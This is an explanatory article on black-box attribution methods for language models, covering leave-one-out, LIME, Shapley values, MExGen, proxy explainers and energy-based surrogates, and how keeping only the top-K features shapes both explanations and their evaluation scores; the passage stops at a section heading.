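# Evaluating black-box explanation methods for language models, and the effect of keeping only the top-K features

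## How black-box explainers work and what top-K selection does

A black-box explainer estimates which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depended on, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It changes the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Because it doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the weights or the input change), the same procedure works on a spam filter, an image classifier or a language model available only through a paid interface. Researchers also call such methods model-agnostic.

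The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, appeared in 2016 and 2017, before the current generation of large language models. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025. Researchers have since adapted both methods to language models. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe versions of LIME for a fake-news detector and SHAP for a tweet classifier. Both models are built on BERT, an early language model from Google.

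An explainer normally returns one number, called an attribution, for each feature. A feature is the unit the explainer removes, which can be a token (the word or word fragment that a language model takes in as one piece), a word, a sentence or a whole document. If the features are words, a 200-word review yields 200 attributions, which is more than most people will read. Top-K selection shortens the list by keeping only the K largest. This can happen at several points in the work, and it can change the conclusion at each of them.

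### The model as a function of a mask

Suppose the input has n features. A mask z is a list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature removed. The explainer treats the whole language model as a function v(z) that takes a mask and returns a number. There are 2ⁿ possible masks.

For a classifier, v(z) is usually the probability that the model gives to its original label when it gets the masked input. A model that writes free text has no label, so *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) holds fixed the model's response to the full input and defines v as the log probability of that response, given the question and the remaining context. The choice of scale matters because a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 are the same size in log probability, but the first is 45 times the second in plain probability.

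An explainer must also choose how to remove a token. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to do this. Some, such as setting the token's internal vector to zero, require access to the model's internals. A black-box explainer can delete the word, replace it with a placeholder, or fill the gap with other plausible words and average the results. The first two often produce an off-distribution input, meaning text unlike anything in the model's training data, which can distort both explanations and the scores people give them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in the methods based on Shapley values, described below.

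The rest of this section uses the example of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a review that consists of two words, "Superb, moving". The model's probability of "positive" is 1 with either word alone or both together, and 0 for the empty review. Real classifiers give less tidy numbers, but ordinary prose often contains this kind of redundancy.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest explainer removes one feature at a time:

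LOOᵢ = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

Removing each of n features in turn takes n + 1 model calls, one for the full input and one for each removal. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied the idea to the words of film reviews, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when that word was erased. Some scores were negative. In the sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" made the correct positive label more likely, so the negative score identified a word that had misled the model.

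Leave-one-out fails on the two-word review. Removing either "superb" or "moving" leaves the other word, and the probability stays at 1. Both words therefore score 0, although the model's output depends on nothing else. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, make the general point that if two parts of an input play the same critical role and only one is necessary, leave-one-out gives each of them zero. *Null importance* (2026) explains in statistical terms that a feature can add nothing once all the others are present and still contribute to smaller sets of features.

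This matters in practice because leave-one-out is still in use. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to sort the passages of a context into those that supported the answer and those whose content the model already held in its weights. The rule discards negative scores, converts the rest into shares, and counts a passage as support if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If no passage has a positive score, they all go into the second class. When a context consists of two passages that are each sufficient to give the answer, both score 0, and the rule attributes the answer to the model's memory even though it came from the context.

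Using the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences alone. In the two-word review, these values would be 1 and 0. In their data, the two correlated at 0.97, so redundancy within paragraphs cannot have had a large effect there. The comparison does not measure redundancy between paragraphs.

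### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removed many features at once. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The surrogate is usually linear:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the attributions. LIME finds them as follows.

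1. It draws N random masks. For each one it picks at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
2. It runs the model on each masked input and stores v(z).
3. It gives each mask a weight for closeness to the full input, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is a distance between the masked and the full input, and σ (the kernel width) sets how fast the weight falls as D grows.
4. It chooses the coefficients that make the weighted error, Σ π(z)·(v(z) − g(z))², as small as possible, while allowing at most K of them to differ from zero.

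LIME calls the model N times per explanation, and the user picks N. Ribeiro and colleagues report that with N = 5,000, explaining a prediction from a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. For a large language model, 5,000 calls per explanation is expensive. With a smaller N, the explanation depends more on which samples are randomly drawn, and Knab and colleagues list instability between repeated runs among LIME's recurring problems.

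The two-word review has only four masks, so one can do the fit by hand. If each mask enters once, D² is the number of words removed, and there is no limit K, each word gets the attribution t/(1 + t), where t = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight of a mask that lacks one word. With a very wide kernel, t is close to 1 and each word gets about 0.5. With σ = 1, each gets 0.27. As the kernel narrows, both attributions shrink to 0, which is the leave-one-out result. So changing the kernel width alone can move the result from "each word accounts for half" to "neither word matters".

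At the wide end, the best-fitting surrogate has an intercept φ₀ of 0.25, so it predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for the full review, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because LIME does not force the surrogate to agree with the model, even on the input being explained.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Put them in a random order, add them to an empty input one by one, and note how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all orders. Written as a sum over every set S of features that leaves out i, it is:

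φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those features remain. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features.

The two words in "Superb, moving" can be added in either order. Adding "superb" first raises the score from 0 to 1, while adding it second leaves the score unchanged, so its average contribution is 0.5. By the same reasoning, "moving" also gets 0.5.

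The result also follows from the four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy. The attributions must add up to the difference between the full and the empty input, which here is 1, and two interchangeable features must get the same value. Features that never change the output must get zero, and attributions must be additive across games. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a corresponding result for linear surrogates and named the attributions SHAP values. Leave-one-out breaks the first condition, since its two zeros do not add up to 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that the leave-one-out score is part of the Shapley value, but with a weight of only 1/n, and the rest of the value comes from adding the feature to smaller sets.

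Even under these conditions, Shapley values depend on how one defines removal. If the model labeled an empty review positive, v would be 1 for all four masks and both Shapley values would be 0. Shapley values also lose information. Take a second review, "Not bad", and a model that outputs 1 only when both words are present. The Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5. Sarpong and Commey work through the same case as a product of two inputs. Equal attributions therefore fit both a model for which either word is enough and a model that needs both.

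An exact calculation requires all 2ⁿ masks. Twenty features already mean more than a million model calls, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond that point. One way out is to sample m random orders, at roughly m × n calls. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes another route. It runs the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces the closeness weights with

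π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(n, |z|) is the number of different masks that keep that many. With these weights, and with every mask in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a mask that keeps one word or nine words weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. LIME's weights only favour masks near the full input, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two weightings divide non-linear effects between features quite differently.

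The formula gives the empty and full masks infinite weight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) therefore requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two masks. In practice, KernelSHAP always includes them and samples the others in proportion to their weights, as the documentation paper for the software package *shapr* (2025) describes. The number of model runs is then the number of masks sampled, plus two, and the result is an estimate. For the two-word review, the constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, and the remaining error, (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)², is smallest when φ₁ and φ₂ are both 0.5.

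| Explainer | Model calls | "Superb, moving" (either word is enough) | "Not bad" (both words are necessary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME, σ = 1, all four masks, no limit K | N, which the user sets | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | sampled masks + 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

### K in the fit and K on the screen

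In its last step, LIME applies the limit K while fitting the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues first used Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, to choose K features, and then refit the surrogate on those features alone. They did this to keep explanations readable, since nobody can take in hundreds of weights. They used a constant K and left other values to future work. Today's software packages have their own defaults.

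With K = 1 and σ = 1, one word in "Superb, moving" keeps its coefficient of 0.27 and the other drops to exactly 0. The two words are interchangeable, so which one is kept depends only on how the program breaks ties. The explanation then implies that the dropped word has no effect. In longer inputs, the remaining coefficients can also change. LIME first randomly chooses how many words to keep, so a mask that keeps one word tends to keep others too, and the coefficients still in the regression can absorb part of the effect of the dropped words.

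Showing only K features is a milder operation, because the explainer still computes all n attributions and displays the largest with their values unchanged. If the display shows only "superb: 0.5", that value is correct, and a reader who knows that the total is 1 can work out that the omitted attributions add up to 0.5. However, "largest" is ambiguous. Ranking by signed value puts words with negative attributions at the bottom, where they are cut, while ranking by absolute value keeps the strongly negative ones. The choice matters to a reader who wants to know what counted against the prediction.

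### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Scoring an explanation also involves K, and the score's meaning depends on which of three qualities it is meant to measure. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter. Usefulness is whether it helps someone do a task, such as predicting the model's next answer or choosing between two models.

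An explanation can be implausible but still faithful and useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high attributions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. They are an implausible account of what makes a text atheist. But the explanation was probably faithful to the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It was also useful, because it gave the user a reason not to trust the 94% accuracy.

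*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. It covers seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. It measures plausibility by comparing an explanation with these human markings, and faithfulness by changing the input and observing how the model responds. The two faithfulness measures, both defined below, are comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better. On film reviews, attention weights, which are numbers from inside the network, agreed best with the human markings (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores). LIME led on comprehensiveness with 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores, but was only just ahead of attention on sufficiency, at 0.093 against 0.097. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, LIME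 came first on all three measures, so the same method can do best on both plausibility and faithfulness.

### Scoring an explanation by its top K

The faithfulness measures in *ERASER* are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both use the probability of the model's original label:

comprehensiveness = v(all features) − v(all features except the top K)

sufficiency = v(all features) − v(only the top K)

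High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the features that mattered ought to hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, because those features ought to carry the prediction by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues set K for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people had marked. Here are the Shapley explanations of the two reviews, with ties broken arbitrarily:

| Review | K | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
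|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb, moving" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Superb, moving" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Not bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Not bad" | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For "Superb, moving", removing the top word changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is as bad as for an explanation that picked words with no influence. Removing the top two words reverses the model's output and earns a perfect score, although the explanation is the same in both rows. The two measures also disagree at K = 1, where one word is fully sufficient but not at all comprehensive. For "Not bad", the attributions are identical, but the disagreement at K = 1 is reversed.

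A comprehensiveness of 0 at K = 1 is the best that any explanation of the first review could achieve, because no single word can change the output. A low score may therefore reflect redundancy in the input rather than a flaw in the explainer. The score becomes informative when compared with those of other explanations of the same inputs at the same K, which is why DeYoung and colleagues report a random ranking alongside each method.

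Because a single K is arbitrary, they also average both measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This removes the need to pick one K, but the number of tokens kept still depends on the length of the text. The top 1% is about eight tokens for the film reviews in their benchmark, which average 774 tokens, but less than one token for the sentence pairs, which average 16.

In this example, average comprehensiveness rises with the length of the review. If "superb" and "moving" appear in a 20-word review whose other 18 words have no influence, and the explainer correctly ranks the two at the top, the five cuts remove at most 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words. Comprehensiveness is then 0 at the first two cuts and 1 at the other three, for an average of 0.6. In a 100-word review the average is 0.8. In the original two-word review it is 0, because even the 50% cut removes only one word. Hase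 and colleagues leave out the 1% cut and average over the other four, which gives 0.75 for the 20-word review and 1 for the 100-word review.

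## MExGen and proxy models: comparing explainers on generative models

An explainer can track changes in the probability that a sentiment classifier returns, but a model that summarizes news articles returns text. Many commercial models return nothing else, so the explainer has to convert each summary into a number. It also has to use few queries, because articles are long and the provider charges for every call. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a framework designed for these conditions, and uses it to compare several explainers on summarization and question answering.

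### Turning text into a number

MExGen runs the model once on the full input and stores the answer as the target. It then removes parts of the input and uses a scalarizer, a function that turns the model's response into a number, to measure how far the model has moved from the target. When the provider reveals token probabilities, MExGen can use the Log Prob scalarizer:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

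Here x is the shortened input, y is the target and ℓ is the number of tokens in the target. As in *AttriBoT*, the model scores its original answer without generating a new one, but S is an average over the tokens of that answer.

When the provider returns only text, the model writes a new answer for every mask, and the scalarizer compares that answer with the target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five such comparisons. Sim turns both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and takes the cosine of the angle between them. BERT uses BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token. BART and SUMM both use the probability that a second language model assigns to the target given the new answer. Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

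One of the paper's examples uses the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the words "and raised" in the context, the model answers "She was born in Houston", which is just as correct but scores 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the original wording. The scalarizer measures similarity to the whole original answer, so "and raised" gets credit for influencing that answer even though the birthplace doesn't depend on it.

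### From sentences to words

Suppose an article has 20 sentences of 20 words each, and the explainer needs 10 model calls per feature. If every word is a feature, the explanation takes 4,000 calls. MExGen first treats each sentence as a feature, which takes 200 calls. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words. If it splits three sentences into words, the second round has 17 sentences and 60 words as features and takes 770 calls, for a total of 970.

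MExGen chooses which sentences to split by rescaling the attributions so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. It splits a sentence if its rescaled attribution reaches a preset threshold and is among the k highest. This is top-K selection in the middle of the computation, and it determines which parts of the explanation are detailed. A sentence that isn't split keeps a single attribution, so a reader can't tell which of its words mattered. Because of the rescaling, the top sentence is always split, even if removing it barely changed the output.

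Any of three algorithms can compute the attributions. The simplest is leave-one-out. C-LIME modifies LIME to make only about 5 or 10 model calls per feature, whereas LIME by default makes thousands regardless of the number of features. C-LIME also removes only a few features at a time, whereas LIME may remove any number. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but removes only the feature in question and some of its neighbours in the text. Because the rest of the text stays in place, two distant sentences that carry the same information both get an attribution of 0, as they would under leave-one-out.

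### Which explainer finds the influential text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested summarization on two collections of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, with three models: DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For question answering, they ran Flan-T5-Large and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from SQuAD, where each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer.

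The MExGen paper compares MExGen with two existing tools. PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP software package, divides the text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same attribution. CaptumLIME is a version of LIME for text generation, and here it used the same sentences and phrases as MExGen. Both tools were allowed at least as many model calls as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

The main score comes from a deletion curve. The evaluator removes features in order of attribution, most important first, and plots the fall in a scalarizer's score against the share of tokens removed. This amounts to computing comprehensiveness at many values of K. Each explainer's score is the area under the curve up to 20% of tokens, and higher is better. The evaluation used the Log Prob scalarizer for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large and SUMM for the other two models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

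| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
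| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

All three MExGen variants beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out is close behind the other two in every row, although it needs only about one call per feature. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered little among methods that used the same features, and much of the gap to PartitionSHAP may come from splitting the text at sentence and phrase boundaries.

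The sampling of masks also matters. On XSUM with DistilBART, the only pairing where CaptumLIME would run, C-LIME did clearly better with the same features and number of calls. CaptumLIME spreads its calls over masks that remove anything from one feature to nearly all of them, while C-LIME stays close to the full article. The deletion curve also stays fairly close to the full article, because it stops at 20% of tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that C-LIME predicts the effect of removing a little text, but weaker evidence about larger removals.

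In some cases, the ranking of explainers depends on K. For Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, PartitionSHAP has the larger area under the curve up to 20% of tokens, but the MExGen curves are higher over the top 5%. For Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, MExGen's initial lead ends between 8% and 13% of tokens, depending on the variant. An evaluator who reported only the top 5% would rank MExGen first in both cases.

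### How far the ranking depends on the scalarizer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also explained the same outputs with different scalarizers and compared the resulting feature rankings. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On XSUM, with C-LIME and DistilBART, the text-only scalarizers mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.95 between BART and SUMM and 0.91 between BERT and Sim. Log Prob correlated with the text-only scalarizers at only 0.43 to 0.58. On SQuAD, with L-SHAP and Flan-T5-Large, those correlations were 0.44 to 0.47.

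This is probably partly because a text-only scalarizer's value changes only when the model's output text changes. If the model produces the same summary after a sentence is removed from the input, all five text-only scalarizers show no effect. Log Prob can still fall, because the same summary can become less probable.

An explainer usually did best when its scalarizer matched the one used for evaluation. Log Prob also did well when evaluated with the other scalarizers, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it whenever probabilities are available. Of the text-only scalarizers, BERT came closest to Log Prob. On XSUM, C-LIME with the BERT scalarizer beat PartitionSHAP even when the evaluation used log probability, which puts C-LIME at a disadvantage. So changing the scalarizer didn't change the ranking of the explainers there, although it changed the ranking of features within an explanation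 a good deal.

The same matching affects a comparison with self-explanations, in which a model ranks the parts of its own input by importance. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, C-LIME's area was 18.9 against 9.5 for the self-explanation when both C-LIME and the evaluation used log probability. When both used BART, the gap was smaller, at 15.4 against 12.4. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, again with BART, the self-explanation scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out and just below C-LIME's 14.1. Some of MExGen's advantage may come from computing its attributions with the same measure the evaluation uses, while the self-explaining model is prompted about importance in general.

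A user study produced yet another ranking. In it, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared highlighted explanations of DistilBART summaries. Of these participants, 57% said the BERT scalarizer better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose Log Prob. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two had nearly tied on the deletion curves. But the participants saw only the text and its colouring and could not check what the model depended on, so their answers measure plausibility. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study is about perception.

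### Explaining a cheaper model instead

MExGen saves money by making fewer calls. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the *AttriBoT* team) make the usual number of calls, but to a cheaper model. They estimate that explaining 50 examples with LIME, at 1,000 perturbations each, would cost more than $100 on GPT-4o. They instead compute the explanation on a small open model, the proxy, and use it to explain the expensive target model. This can work only if the two models respond similarly to missing text, so the method includes two checks.

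The first check happens once per task. For a sample of inputs on which the proxy and the target give the same answer, it computes both the proxy explanation and the target's own explanation, which they call the oracle. It then computes

d = fidelity of the proxy explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the oracle explanation

After each new input, the method updates a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. The proxy passes as soon as the whole interval lies above zero, and fails if the interval falls below zero or if there is still no decision after 50 inputs. The second check compares the proxy's answer with the target's for every input that needs an explanation. If the answers differ, the method explains the target directly.

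Checking a confidence interval after every sample raises the chance of a wrong decision above the nominal 5%, because each check is another chance for a random error. Still, on average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed reached the required fidelity on the full dataset. With LIME, the check approved only 76% to 80% of the proxies that met this requirement, compared with 96% to 97% with KernelSHAP.

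### What "over 90% fidelity" means

Fidelity here is a property of the surrogate. Liu and colleagues take perturbed versions of an input, run the target model on them, and count how often the surrogate gives the same answer. For a proxy explanation, the surrogate comes from the small model's responses, but the answers it has to match are those of the target. They tested 12 models on sentiment analysis (SST), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short factual answers (Natural Questions), with further checks on three other datasets. These are the fidelities, in percent, of LIME explanations when GPT-4o is the target:

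| Dataset | GPT-4o's own explanation | Proxy: Qwen2.5-7B | Proxy: Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.7 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Natural Questions | 97.7 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Large Movie Review | 78.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| Fake News | 84.0 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Web Questions | 90.1 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

The headline fidelity of over 90% is relative to the first column. On the long film reviews, Qwen2.5-7B matches GPT-4o's answer on 70.9% of perturbations. GPT-4o's own explanation reaches 78.4%, so the ratio is 90.4%.

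A ratio like this is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative explanation would score. If GPT-4o labeled 85% of the shortened versions of a review positive, a surrogate that always predicts "positive" would have a fidelity of 85%. That is 93% of GPT-4o's own 91.7% on SST, so the surrogate would pass the 90% threshold without identifying any influential words.

Surrogates can also agree on every label and still give different attributions. For the two-word review "Superb, moving", the surrogates 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.2 + 0.7z₁ + 0.4z₂ both give the right label for all four masks, with 0.5 as the threshold. Both therefore have perfect fidelity, but the first weights the words equally and the second gives "superb" nearly twice the weight of "moving". High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that the proxy's top K features are the same as the target's.

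Liu and colleagues report that proxy explanations for GPT-4o cost on average 9.5% as much as explaining the model directly. Their cost ratios give that average only when the best proxy runs on the user's own hardware and counts as free. If the user pays for the best proxy through an API, the average is about 13%, and across all the proxies that passed the check it is about 17%. Savings also depend on how often the two models disagree. With free proxies, explanations cost about 4% of the direct cost on Natural Questions but 18% on MMLU. Paid proxies save much less when the target model is already cheap, as GPT-4o mini is.

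All 12 models date from 2024, and Liu and colleagues expect the match between small and large models to weaken on tasks that need heavy reasoning. They released the perturbations and the models' outputs as a dataset called XLLM-Bench, so other researchers can test new explainers or proxies without paying to query the models again.

### Pruning prompts and removing poisoned examples

Liu and colleagues then applied the explanations to prompts that contain worked examples for GPT-4o to imitate, treating each example as one feature. In the first task, they deleted examples, starting with those with the lowest KernelSHAP attributions, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight sets of questions, they could delete 55% of the examples using the proxy explanations, 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations, and 46% when deleting in random order. Two existing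 compression methods, AttnComp and LLMLingua, averaged 51% and 50%.

The proxy reaches a reported 91.3% of the oracle's performance. Random deletion reaches about 75% by the same calculation, because many of the examples were unnecessary. The proxy explanations therefore close about two-thirds of the gap between random deletion and the oracle.

For the second task, they added poisoned examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy afterwards was 90.7% with proxy explanations, 91.5% with GPT-4o's own explanations and 79.6% after random deletion. On the other two datasets, accuracy with proxy explanations was within 0.2 percentage points of accuracy with GPT-4o's own.

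Both tasks measure GPT-4o after a change to its prompt, so they test whether the proxy's attributions carry over. But they measure correct answers, whereas a faithful explanation has to account for a model's outputs whether they are right or wrong. A poisoned example, such as one with a false label, would probably hurt almost any model, and a careful reader could find it without running GPT-4o. One would expect the near-tie between proxy and oracle if the task depended mainly on the quality of the examples and very little on anything specific to GPT-4o.

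The compression task is more informative on this point. GPT-4o's own explanations did better than the proxy's on all eight sets of questions, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. This suggests that which examples could be removed depended partly on the model answering the questions, and that the proxy's explanations didn't fully capture this. However, the task tests only whether the ranking of whole examples is good enough to remove the lowest-ranked ones, not whether the attributions are right for any particular answer.

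### RoPE-LIME: a proxy without the check

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) further separates the explanation from the model that produced the output. GPT-4o mini generates an answer once. A smaller open model, Qwen-8B, then computes the token probabilities of that fixed answer given many masked versions of the input, and a weighted linear regression converts the changes in these probabilities into attributions. This provides something like the Log Prob scalarizer for a closed model, but the probabilities come from Qwen-8B. The final attributions are absolute values, so they don't show whether a part of the input supports or opposes the answer.

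The K in their sampling scheme, Sparse-K, is the number of active features in each mask, not a limit on how many features the explanation contains.

For each of 50 general-knowledge questions, Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words by hand. They scored each method's word ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random order scores 0.5. RoPE-LIME scored 0.563, and gSMILE, an earlier method that has the closed model generate a new answer for every mask, scored 0.431.

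Picov and Goru also tested Sparse-K on questions from HotpotQA, treating the supporting sentences that annotators had marked as the correct explanation. Sparse-K beat leave-one-out in every group of questions, for example by 0.641 to 0.447 in the group with six to eight sentences. However, they chose the best of many Sparse-K settings for each group using the same questions they report on. In the group with the most sentences, which had only 24 questions, the best setting scored 0.815 and the second best 0.683.

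Both tests measure plausibility. Neither removes a highlighted word and reruns GPT-4o mini, so they don't show whether the attributions describe that model. Qwen-8B might need a sentence for a fact that GPT-4o mini can produce without it, in which case the attribution would be correct only for Qwen-8B. The task-level check of Liu and colleagues is designed to catch such mismatches, and it requires at most 50 explanations of the target model.

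### A trained surrogate on WikiBio

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a stand-in from scratch. Their method, ESCI, starts with the target model's responses to 20,000 prompts. One network learns to give low scores, or energies, to prompts and responses that belong together and high scores to mismatched pairs. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen response sentence, so that the remaining sentences fit it badly. After training, explaining a response requires no calls to the target model. The version of LIME they compare it with makes 1,000 calls per prompt, so ESCI makes fewer calls in total once a user has explained more than 20 prompts.

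One of their test sets comes from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies with their fact boxes. They turned each box into short sentences such as "The debutyear is 1993." and told the model to write a biography from those facts alone. To score an explanation of one biography sentence, they ran the model again with only the selected facts, and once more with those facts removed. They measured how much of the original sentence remained in each new text. The score is the first measurement minus the second, so higher is better. They call the second measurement alone "comprehensiveness", and lower is better, which is the reverse of the definition given earlier.

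They measured survival in three ways: whether the new text implies the original sentence (entailment), how close its nearest sentence is in meaning (cosine similarity), and how probable the model finds the original sentence given the shortened prompt (log-likelihood). These are the resulting scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
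| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, fitted to BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's self-explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching selects the facts that share words with the biography sentence, without querying the model. It ranks fourth of these five under entailment but first by a wide margin under log-likelihood. On this task a model mostly restates the facts, so shared words may be a good guide to which facts it used. But log-likelihood also favours facts that contain the sentence's exact tokens and gives little credit to paraphrases.

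The changes are just as large when Gemma-2-9B is the target. Its self-explanation has the best entailment score of the eight black-box methods, 0.289, but a negative cosine similarity score, −0.065. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard and conclude that ESCI beats the target models' self-explanations, but ESCI's entailment score for Gemma is only 0.228. For Llama, LIME scores higher than ESCI in all three columns, so the main argument for ESCI is its efficiency.

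Removing the selected facts also lowered the entailment score less than one might expect. Without the facts ESCI selected, Llama still scored 0.512 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to write a plausible biography from what it learned in training, which is a general problem for deletion tests.

Two other features of the test could have the same effect. The entailment score ignores the verdict "neutral" and divides the rest between "implies" and "contradicts". A new biography that never mentions a birthplace neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about one, so it could score near 0.5 even if the model drew nothing from memory. The prompts are also redundant. In the printed example, about the baseball player Craig Paquette, his name appears in the instruction and again in two of the facts.

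The comparison doesn't hold K fixed either. ESCI keeps every sentence whose score exceeds a small threshold, while the methods that use the model's internals or probabilities keep every sentence with a positive score. Selecting more sentences tends to improve the score on both halves of the test, because more facts remain in the first run and fewer in the second. This is probably why random selection, which picks only a few sentences, scores well below zero. A method that selected every sentence would score close to the maximum.

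## LIME and KernelSHAP: fitting an explanation with only K features

The methods in the WikiBio comparison chose which facts to keep after computing their attributions. LIME applies its limit K earlier, while fitting the surrogate, and KernelSHAP in the SHAP package now does the same by default. This earlier limit changes the attributions themselves. A word that stays in the surrogate can get twice the value it would have if the fit included every word.

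### Why LIME has a limit

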